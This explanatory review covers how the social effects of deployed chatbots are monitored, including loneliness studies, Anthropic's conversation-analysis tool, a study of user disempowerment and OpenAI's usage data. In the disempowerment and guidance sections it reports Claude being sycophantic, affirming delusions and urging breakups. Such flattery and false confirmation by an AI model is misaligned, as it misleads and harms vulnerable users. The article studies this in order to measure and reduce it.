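# Monitoring the social effects of deployed AI systems: what it can and cannot detect, and what contextual experts add

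## What is watched after release, and what counts as detecting an effect

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system, its use or its effects after the system has entered real use. Companies that build AI systems, businesses that put those systems into products, academic researchers and government agencies all do it, but they look for different things. An engineer may want to know whether a chatbot still answers correctly after an update, a regulator whether it complies with the law, and a psychologist whether people who talk to it every evening see less of their friends. The psychologist's question is about social impact, meaning a change that a system causes in people's lives, relationships, work or institutions, as distinct from the quality of its outputs. Social impact is harder to measure than output quality, partly because most of the evidence for it lies outside the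 system.

### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

Developers test their systems before release, mostly with benchmarks, which score a model's answers on a fixed set of tasks. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks for generative AI score single replies to single questions, and so leave out how people interpret an answer and what they do with it. A benchmark can show that a chatbot gives sensible advice about a quarrel with one's sister, but not how the advice affects the sister or a user who comes back for such advice every week for a year.

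Tests before release also leave out settings in which a system will be used. Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale* that a system may perform differently once someone connects it to a web browser or uses it in a new context, and that nobody can anticipate every consequence of two AI systems interacting. To study effects over time, Schwartz and colleagues propose field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system repeatedly over days or weeks while researchers observe how they adapt. These tests would come closer to ordinary life than a benchmark does, but they would run in a protected environment under partly controlled conditions, and a change in someone's friendships may well take longer than a few weeks to appear.

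*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect whatever is hard to study, and that most downstream social effects are hard to predict in a laboratory. It also cites a systematic study of harmlessness benchmarks, which found that many of them mostly tracked a model's general capability.

### What the US standards institute counts as monitoring

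*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* is the most systematic official account. It was published in March 2026 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, and written by Rao, Keller and colleagues. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside specialists and one for 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the literature into six categories of monitoring.

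| Category | Guiding question | A gap or barrier within it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift and declining performance |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little research on feedback loops between people and AI |
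| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the system |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Defining metrics for benefits to people |

This is a record of what practitioners believe they lack. Rao and colleagues did not test which monitoring methods work.

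Its scope is also narrower than the last row of the table suggests. To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues covered only measurements of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. Monitoring "large-scale impacts" therefore means measuring properties of a system that have wide consequences, and largely excludes the consequences themselves, such as a change in employment or in how many people feel lonely. An organisation could in principle report on all six categories without finding out whether its system had affected people's lives.

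The gaps under human factors come closest to the psychologist's question. Providers often do not know who their users are, and one workshop participant remarked that the stakes change if they are children or people in elder care. Providers also know little about how users change their behaviour as they grow used to a system. Usage records do not establish what a person intended by a request, and Anthropic acknowledges this limit in Clio, its tool for analysing conversations. Asking people directly is also difficult, because users ignore pop-up surveys or answer them mainly when they are unhappy. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the subject may be relatively underexplored.

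On large-scale impacts, participants asked how to define impact and how anyone would notice that a harm falls mostly on certain groups. Databases of AI incidents are poorly suited to harms that are spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also harder to monitor because their developers cannot easily track what happens to them after release.

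### Where the evidence sits

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) present a broader scheme that does include society at large. They distinguish three sources of data by what the data describe and who usually has them.

- **Model integration and use** covers which businesses build on a model, in which sectors and regions, and how heavily. The companies that host models hold much of this. The US Census Bureau gets at part of it by surveying firms about their use of AI.
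- **Application use** covers what happens when people use a particular product. The evidence includes conversation logs, user feedback and field tests, and the application's developer usually holds it.
- **Incidents and impacts** covers accidents, near-misses and effects on society. Researchers collect it from incident reports, from surveys of affected people and from indicators such as employment rates or income disparity.

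Stein and colleagues argue that governments should link the three. To study how chatbots affect loneliness, for example, a researcher would need data on both. A chatbot company knows how long a customer talks to its product each night but little about the customer's friends, while a public health survey may record how lonely people feel but not whether they use chatbots.

Linking the data is difficult in practice. Conversations are private, and people who agree to donate their logs may differ from those who refuse. Companies that must report misuse have a reason to look for it less. Stein and colleagues write that causal connections "can be inferred" once the data are linked, which seems optimistic. Linked records would show whether heavy users are lonelier, but not what causes the difference.

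Schwartz and colleagues instead classify effects by their distance from the system. First-order effects are the system's immediate outputs. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences that may follow when people use it, and third-order effects are broader changes that may result from AI's role in society. For example, a comforting reply is a first-order effect. If the person who receives it gradually stops calling friends for comfort, that is a second-order effect, and a general shift in whom people expect to confide in would be a third-order one. In their account, benchmarks capture only first-order effects, while tests that involve real users can capture some second-order ones. For third-order effects, they look to programme evaluation, which is used to study whether an intervention changed anything in the world.

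### Noticing, counting and attributing

"Detecting" an effect through monitoring can mean three things. In the strict sense, it means noticing that something is occurring, without yet knowing how often or why. It can also mean measuring prevalence, which is the share of conversations, users or people affected. Or it can mean attribution, which requires showing that a system caused the outcome and how much of the outcome it caused. Evidence that is good enough for one of these tasks can be worthless for another, as with loneliness among chatbot users.

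Noticing a possible social effect is easier than measuring how common it is. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis, a method in which researchers read people's accounts and group them by recurring subject, one of which is loneliness. Users describe turning to a chatbot when they felt sad or disconnected. Some describe it as a substitute for human company, while others insist that real relationships are still important. Even a handful of such accounts would be enough to establish that lonely people use chatbots for comfort and that some of them worry about it. But researchers couldn't calculate a rate from any number of these accounts, because people who describe their experience may not resemble those who keep it to themselves.

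Estimates of how common a use of AI is depend on who is sampled and whether people or conversations are counted. In the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 38 respondents (13.8%) used chatbots for companionship or to feel less lonely. The researchers note that this figure can't be applied to the general population, because they recruited only people who already used chatbots for mental health support. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 active ChatGPT users. Relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations they collected, but only a fifth of the participants said they had never used AI for social purposes.

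Monitoring also depends on construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* defines loneliness as a perceived gap between the social connection people want and the connection they have. Hours spent alone would therefore be a poor measure of it, since some people are content with little company. Even two reasonable questionnaires can give different results. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use predicted no significant decline. Dunn's explanation is that the broader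 measure captures something that changes more slowly. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and a headline about chatbots and "loneliness" could rest on either measure.

Choosing between such measures takes some knowledge of the people concerned. Contextual experts are people who know the setting where a system is used, such as social scientists, clinicians, teachers and members of affected communities. Schwartz and colleagues call for involving them because AI development tends to oversimplify the details of a setting that are needed to make a measurement valid and interpret its result.

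Attribution is the hardest of the three tasks because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the system. "Without the system" could also mean several things. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. So whether the chatbot "helps" depends on what the student would otherwise have been doing.

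Without an experiment, researchers have to compare users with other people, and the two groups may have differed from the start. A confounder is a factor that influences both the use of a system and the outcome, so it can make one appear to cause the other when it doesn't. Age may be a confounder for chatbot use and loneliness. Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, surveyed 361 people and found that those aged 18 to 24 used chatbots more often than those aged 48 to 54, and were also lonelier. If the two groups are combined, chatbot use will tend to go with loneliness even if chatbots have no effect on it. The outcome can also influence use of the system. In Folk and Dunn's data, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

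Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) adjusted for household, health and digital circumstances among 427 people in Guangzhou, but it surveyed them only once, so it cannot show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Following people for longer only partly solves this problem. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for conversation with artificial characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Sustained social use was associated with lower well-being, and less time spent with other people mainly accounted for the link. But the study measured time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order of events remains uncertain,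 and nearly two-thirds of the original group were missing from that survey.

Random assignment deals with confounders that nobody has thought of, because chance alone decides who goes without the system. Zhao and colleagues asked some of their 625 participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell about a tenth of a standard deviation further in the two-week group, a small effect. Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%), and although the researchers corrected for this statistically, it leaves some doubt about so small a difference. Still, a survey of users could not supply this kind of evidence. Participants used AI mostly for practical tasks, and some reported that they asked friends or colleagues for help instead during the break, so searching their conversations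 for signs of loneliness would probably have missed the effect.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested three weeks of regular conversation with a companion chatbot. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the result as no overall effect on loneliness relative to a control group that played word games. This differs from the result of the trial described above, but the two are compatible. That trial took general-purpose assistants away from established users, while this one assigned people to a single companion product, so they estimated different counterfactuals.

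Even a successful experiment may not show which system caused an effect. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants, so their result applies to AI assistants as a group and cannot be attributed to ChatGPT specifically. Attribution is harder outside experiments because people use several products and the products change. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, accept that direct attribution to a specific model may not be possible. They recommend tracking indicators of effects on labour, the environment and the circulation of synthetic content to understand emerging patterns. That may be the realistic approach for many social effects, but a change in an indicator is detection in the strict sense, which does not establish the cause.

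## Usage logs: what conversations reveal about use

A usage log is a provider's record of what users and a system said and did. A chatbot's log consists mostly of conversations, which show what people ask for and receive more directly than any other source. Because the log already exists, the provider doesn't have to recruit participants or rely on people's memories.

Usage logs are difficult to study. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes the problems Anthropic had to solve when it built a tool to analyze conversations with its Claude chatbot. People tell chatbots private things. Employees who read the conversations would face repetitive and sometimes distressing material, and they could never keep up with millions of messages a day. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their findings secret from competitors. Anthropic therefore had Claude read the conversations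 and showed researchers only descriptions of groups of them. The company called the tool Clio until August 2026, when it announced the new name, Anthropic Insights, in a notice on the page that had introduced the tool, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

### How Anthropic Insights works

The tool turns a large sample of conversations into counts and short descriptions in six steps.

1. It draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period. Samples have ranged from about 250,000 conversations to 1.5 million.
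2. It answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Anthropic calls these questions facets. Software can answer some of them directly, such as how many messages the user sent. Claude answers the others, such as what task the user is working on or whether the assistant pushed back.
3. For an open-ended facet, Claude writes a brief summary and has instructions to leave out private information. Multiple-choice and numerical answers need no further processing, and the tool simply adds them up.
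4. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A method called K-means clustering then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of several central points, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
5. The tool merges or discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
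6. Claude examines a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a description. A further automated check removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information, and the tool arranges the rest in a hierarchy that runs from a few dozen broad subjects to thousands of narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations this way at only $48.81. Researchers also do not need to know in advance what they are looking for. In a sample of one million conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10%, but the tool also found clusters about interpreting dreams and running fantasy role-playing games. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to concern care for the elderly. In its safety work, Anthropic used the tool to find a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines,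 a pattern that can be invisible in any single conversation.

These are good examples of detection in the strict sense. But the minimum cluster size, set to protect privacy, limits even this kind of detection. A harm that affects only a handful of people may never appear as its own cluster, however serious it is.

The privacy protection has held up fairly well. Tamkin and colleagues could not offer a mathematical guarantee because the tool produces free text, so they relied on testing. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a set of published clusters. They identified no one, although they linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software. Anthropic reports this test in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) and says it will substantially raise the minimum cluster sizes in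 future studies. That should improve privacy but make rare harms even harder to detect.

### How to read a cluster

The same appendix contains Anthropic's guidance for three outside research groups that used the tool in 2026. The guidance is unusually frank about what can go wrong, and most of it applies to any system that uses a language model to summarise conversations.

If a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will supply one even where the conversation gives no basis for it. In Anthropic's invented example, the facet is the user's attitude to running, and Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting still. The consequences are worse when the question is about harm. If Claude is asked what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, it will find some fault in all of them, and problems will then appear to be everywhere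 in the clusters. Anthropic recommends always including a "nothing notable" option in such questions. It also withheld all the answers to one question from a research group at Oxford, because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading descriptions.

The labels may also overstate severity. The instructions for writing them slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, because the tool was meant to help find abuse. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked about one. As a result, ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A label tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in its cluster, so the typical conversation may be much milder.

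Cluster sizes are also unstable. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Claude may describe the same behaviour in different words, which can split one subject across several clusters, and a small cluster may combine several unrelated activities. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, cover more than one topic. A cluster twice the size of another therefore does not show that the behaviour is twice as common.

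The published accuracy figures apply only to topics. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and the tool assigned 94% of them to the right category, against 5% for random guessing. Recognising that a conversation is about divorce is a different task from recognising that the user is becoming dependent on the chatbot. The original paper did not test how accurately the tool identifies the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and Anthropic warns against citing the paper's accuracy figures for those uses. For most questions about social impact, researchers therefore need separate evidence that the tool measures what they intend it to measure.

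Anthropic advises measuring prevalence with a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into predefined categories, and using clusters only to learn what each category contains.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt at this approach in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). They used Claude to look for signs that Claude was undermining its users' judgement. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the others are affiliated with the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. The team analysed 1,499,397 conversations from consumer accounts, randomly sampled from 12 to 19 December 2025.

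They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions are out of line with those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or press them to rank economic needs above a concern for nature that they really hold. The person might also ask the system to write their public comment and submit one that misstates their position.

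The definition of disempowerment leaves out several things that people often worry about. Losing a skill does not count unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Deferring to an authority does not count in itself either. These exclusions make the concept more precise but also difficult to observe, because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript.

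The researchers therefore measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to any of the three distortions. They also measured four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and treating it as an authority. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 (7.35% of the sample). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

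| What Claude rated | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or gives fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
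| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in imminent danger | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user treats the AI as a sovereign or divine authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

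The rates are shares of all conversations in the sample. The rates for mild and moderate cases are approximate and come from a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study.

Severe cases were rare, but a low rate can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Applying the same rate is a large assumption, since other chatbots have different users and behave differently.

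The ranking of the three distortions depends on which severity levels are counted. Action distortion is the rarest among severe cases but the most common when moderate cases are included, with 13,172 conversations, against 7,883 for value judgement distortion and 7,200 for reality distortion. A newspaper could therefore cite the same study to report either that chatbots mainly distort beliefs or that they mainly take over decisions.

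Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion. The rate was roughly 5% for society and culture and for health, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. (The chart in Anthropic's summary shows somewhat higher rates for the first three subjects, including about 9.5% for relationships.) An average over all conversations therefore depends as much on how many programmers use Claude as on how it treats people who ask about their marriages, and it would fall if more programmers signed up, even if nothing improved for anyone else.

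All four amplifying factors were associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential, as the researchers expected. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the same model rated both the amplifying factors and the distortions from the same transcript. A conversation that seemed alarming overall may therefore have received high ratings on everything.

In some clusters of conversations, users described being followed or spied on, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. In others, it agreed that the user was a prophet or a divine being. When users asked whether their partners were manipulative, Claude, having heard only one side, called the partners toxic and recommended leaving. For some users, it wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing too readily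 with what the user already believed, and it rarely fabricated things outright. Users mostly asked for this kind of response and seldom objected to it.

### Why disempowerment potential is not observed harm

Suppose someone asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship and sends it unchanged. The help was useful if the message says what the person wanted to say but could not put into words, but it may have been disastrous if the person only wanted to complain about a bad week. The transcript and its rating could be identical in both cases. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but most people would not conclude from this that the patient has been harmed.

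The researchers looked for signs that the potential had become real, which they call "actualised" disempowerment. The signs included acting on a false idea, for beliefs, and expressing regret, for actions, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actualised action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). They found no cases for value judgements.

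Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, because people who regret something may not go back and tell the chatbot, and people with false beliefs may not know they are false. This is reasonable for missed cases, but the classifiers could also have flagged conversations wrongly, and the researchers checked them against only a handful of genuine examples. Even a correctly flagged conversation does not establish that the chatbot caused the harm. A man who regrets an angry message to his ex-wife might have sent an angrier one without the chatbot's help, and the log cannot show whether he would have.

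### User ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings for all three types of distortion. The share was below average in conversations with signs of actualised action distortion, which is unsurprising because regret was one of the signs. It was above average for actualised reality distortion, where people appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it.

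The study also reports below-average ratings for actualised value judgement distortion, but this result deserves little weight because the researchers developing the classifier could not find any genuine examples to check it against.

These ratings matter for monitoring because a company might treat satisfaction as a sign that its product is doing people good. They also matter for training, since developers often train chatbots to produce responses that people prefer. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, which scores possible replies and is used in training to favour those with high scores. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and selected the ones that the preference model scored highest. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies, which suggests that the preference model was neither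 increasing such behaviour in Claude nor preventing it.

The rated conversations were also the only ones that could show change over time, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common during the year, especially from about June 2025. The increase followed the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to them. The rise continued over several months, whereas a new model would be expected to produce a sudden jump.

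The rate rose partly because people had begun to talk about more personal subjects, but it also rose within the subjects where it was already high. Other possibilities are harder to rule out. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Better models could also have produced an apparent increase. If Claude makes fewer mistakes in ordinary tasks, fewer people will send a thumbs down about bad code, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. The trend is therefore a reason to investigate, but it cannot show that Claude became more disempowering.

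### False alarms

All these rates depend on how well the classifiers work, and even a very accurate classifier can still give a misleading total for rare events. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag.

In an invented example, 1 in 1,300 conversations is severe, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million conversations, about 769 are severe, and the classifier flags 692 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,231 that are not severe, or 999. It flags 1,691 in total, so the apparent rate is about 1 in 590, more than twice the true rate. Nearly six in ten of the flagged conversations are false alarms.

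The problem mostly disappears when the category is common. If 8% of a million conversations were true cases, the same classifier would find 72,000 of the 80,000 and add only 920 false alarms. This is one reason to trust the disempowerment study's comparison between relationships and software more than its exact rate of severe cases.

The classifier in that study must have had a higher specificity than the invented one, because it flagged only 0.076% of conversations as severe for reality distortion, and its false alarms cannot have exceeded that share. But even within that limit, a small difference in specificity has a large effect on the estimated rate. With a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 99.99% would put the true rate at about 1 in 1,400, close to the published figure, while a specificity of 99.95% would put it at about 1 in 3,500.

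The published checks cannot settle which is closer to the truth. A human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with those of Claude Opus 4.5. The two agreed exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96%, but the second figure counts a confusion between moderate and severe as a success. The researchers also selected many conversations that looked severe. This helps test whether the classifier recognises severe cases, but provides little evidence of how often it raises false alarms on ordinary ones. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations, someone would have to check about 30,000 of them and find no false alarms.

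The results include some false alarms. The classifier for authority projection was supposed to find people who treated Claude as their superior, but the second most common pattern it found was people who made Claude call them "Master", which is the reverse. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the initial screening also wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

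Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise estimate. Checking the classifier more thoroughly would be difficult because the current privacy protections, which make the analysis acceptable, also prevent researchers from reading the conversations it flags. Researchers could instead check conversations that users have agreed to share, but those users may differ from everyone else.

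### OpenAI's data and the demand for advice

OpenAI also classifies ChatGPT conversations automatically. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) traces the product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Early users were disproportionately male, but the gender gap narrowed sharply. Growth was faster in lower-income countries.

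Unlike that single study, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides data from a continuing series that anyone can download and reuse. Seven of its nine authors also worked on that study. The data on individuals describe how people around the world are adopting ChatGPT, where they are, and how much of their use is for work. The data on businesses track adoption across industries and business functions. Because OpenAI updates the series, researchers can follow changes in use and could in principle compare them with changes in a country's employment or health. However, the data do not measure whether users are better or worse off.

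The company also decides what to include. Anthropic, itself an AI company, observes that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' questions rather than those of outside researchers. Companies can also leave usage figures unpublished. On 29 November 2026, The New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that it had received from an employee. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the document put requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems, figures that OpenAI has not published. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) gives the same figures.

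The document also described a review of ChatGPT's relationship advice by OpenAI staff. They warned that ChatGPT could inflame a user's emotions, start analysing a situation before it had enough context, and give definite answers to unanswerable questions such as "Will he love me again?" OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions handle difficult questions about relationships. The reported findings concern the quality of the advice and do not cover what happened to the people who followed it.

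The 15% figure is also hard to compare with others. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations in a sample from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance. (Faisal mistakenly attributes this result to the sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025.) Anthropic counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, not requests for facts or general opinions. Of the guidance conversations, 12% were about relationships, or about 0.7% of all the conversations examined. The corresponding share for ChatGPT is about 7%, nearly half of the 15%.

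ChatGPT users may really be ten times as likely as Claude users to ask about their relationships, since so many people use Claude for programming. But the definitions could explain some of the gap. "Interpersonal problems" may include colleagues and neighbours, and "life advice" may include questions that Anthropic would have classified as requests for information. Anthropic also kept only one conversation per user, about 639,000 out of a million conversations, so people who ask for advice every day counted no more than people who asked once. Without OpenAI's definitions and sampling method, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference is real.

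Anthropic then measured sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with or flatter users when it should challenge them. Its classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The company used these patterns to create training material for its next models, which were less sycophantic when it tested them on difficult conversations. Logs are well suited to this purpose because they contain the sycophantic replies, but they are much less suited to finding out whether anyone's relationship improved.

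### What the logs omit

Most obviously, usage logs don't show what happens outside the chat. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or other sources. Anthropic could not tell whom the others might have asked if Claude had not been available, or whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. The logs also don't show what happens to the people users talk about. If a woman stops speaking to her brother after a chatbot calls him abusive, he is affected as much as she is, but the log contains nothing from him.

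The disempowerment study examined each conversation in isolation, so it could miss patterns across a user's history. Someone who asks for reassurance in forty separate chats over a month might appear as forty unremarkable conversations, although a psychologist would want to know about the repetition. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, analysis across several conversations and randomised trials to fill such gaps, and OpenAI has combined an analysis of ChatGPT conversations with a trial.

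Logs also leave out people who don't use the system, who would be the most natural comparison group. This omission can hide harm among former users. A person who gives up a chatbot because it made her miserable disappears from later samples, which may raise the average satisfaction of those who remain.

Each company's logs cover only its own product. The New York Times article described a hedge-fund worker in his twenties who used both ChatGPT and Claude to manage his dating life, asking for help with his profile and uploading transcripts of his dates to Claude. Neither company could see how much he relied on chatbots for dating overall. In the disempowerment study, some users with grandiose beliefs cited other AI systems' replies as further confirmation, so a belief that one chatbot appears to have encouraged may have begun with another.

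Business customers are another gap. The published studies that use Anthropic Insights on Claude.ai conversations cover consumer accounts. The original Clio study and the 2026 pilot with outside researchers explicitly excluded Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers, as well as customers who reach Claude through its programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own products. A counselling app or tutoring service built this way could therefore affect many vulnerable people without appearing in these studies. OpenAI's data on businesses partly fill this gap for its own products, but they track only adoption and use.

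Finally, it can be unclear from a log whether a user is serious, or even whose life a conversation is about. Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifier to ignore fiction and role-play when rating reality distortion, but it had to infer from the text alone whether a user was pretending. Faisal mentions a psychotherapist in Portugal who uploads transcripts of her client sessions to ChatGPT to review her own work. A classifier that attributed a client's words to her would wrongly record her as a user in distress.

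## Social scientists and other contextual experts in monitoring

An algorithm can accurately predict what its makers asked it to and still do harm if they chose the wrong thing to predict. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that some American hospitals used to choose which patients with complex needs would be offered extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the extra care.

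The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and did so about equally well for both groups, so anyone monitoring its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But among patients at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it, so the score underestimated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap in health would have raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

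The researchers found the error with ordinary statistics, but only because they asked whether cost was a fair stand-in for need. The team included physicians and an economist, who knew that American patients with the same illness do not receive the same care. Contextual experts can help with this problem of construct validity by defining what a measurement should capture. They can also interpret ambiguous signs, recognise harms specific to a place, and watch people use a system.

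### Clinicians and the definition of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the most detailed public example from a chatbot company. It describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of distress in a conversation and to good and bad replies, and outside experts reviewed the definitions.

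OpenAI's taxonomy for emotional reliance shows why a company might want help from contextual experts. It defines such reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Time spent is easier to measure, but it would rank a novelist who drafts with ChatGPT all day above a teenager who has stopped seeing friends. Even with the right definition, a classifier still has to infer these things from text.

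With these definitions, OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed each kind of sign in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows also overlap because one person may show several kinds of sign, so adding them would count some people more than once.

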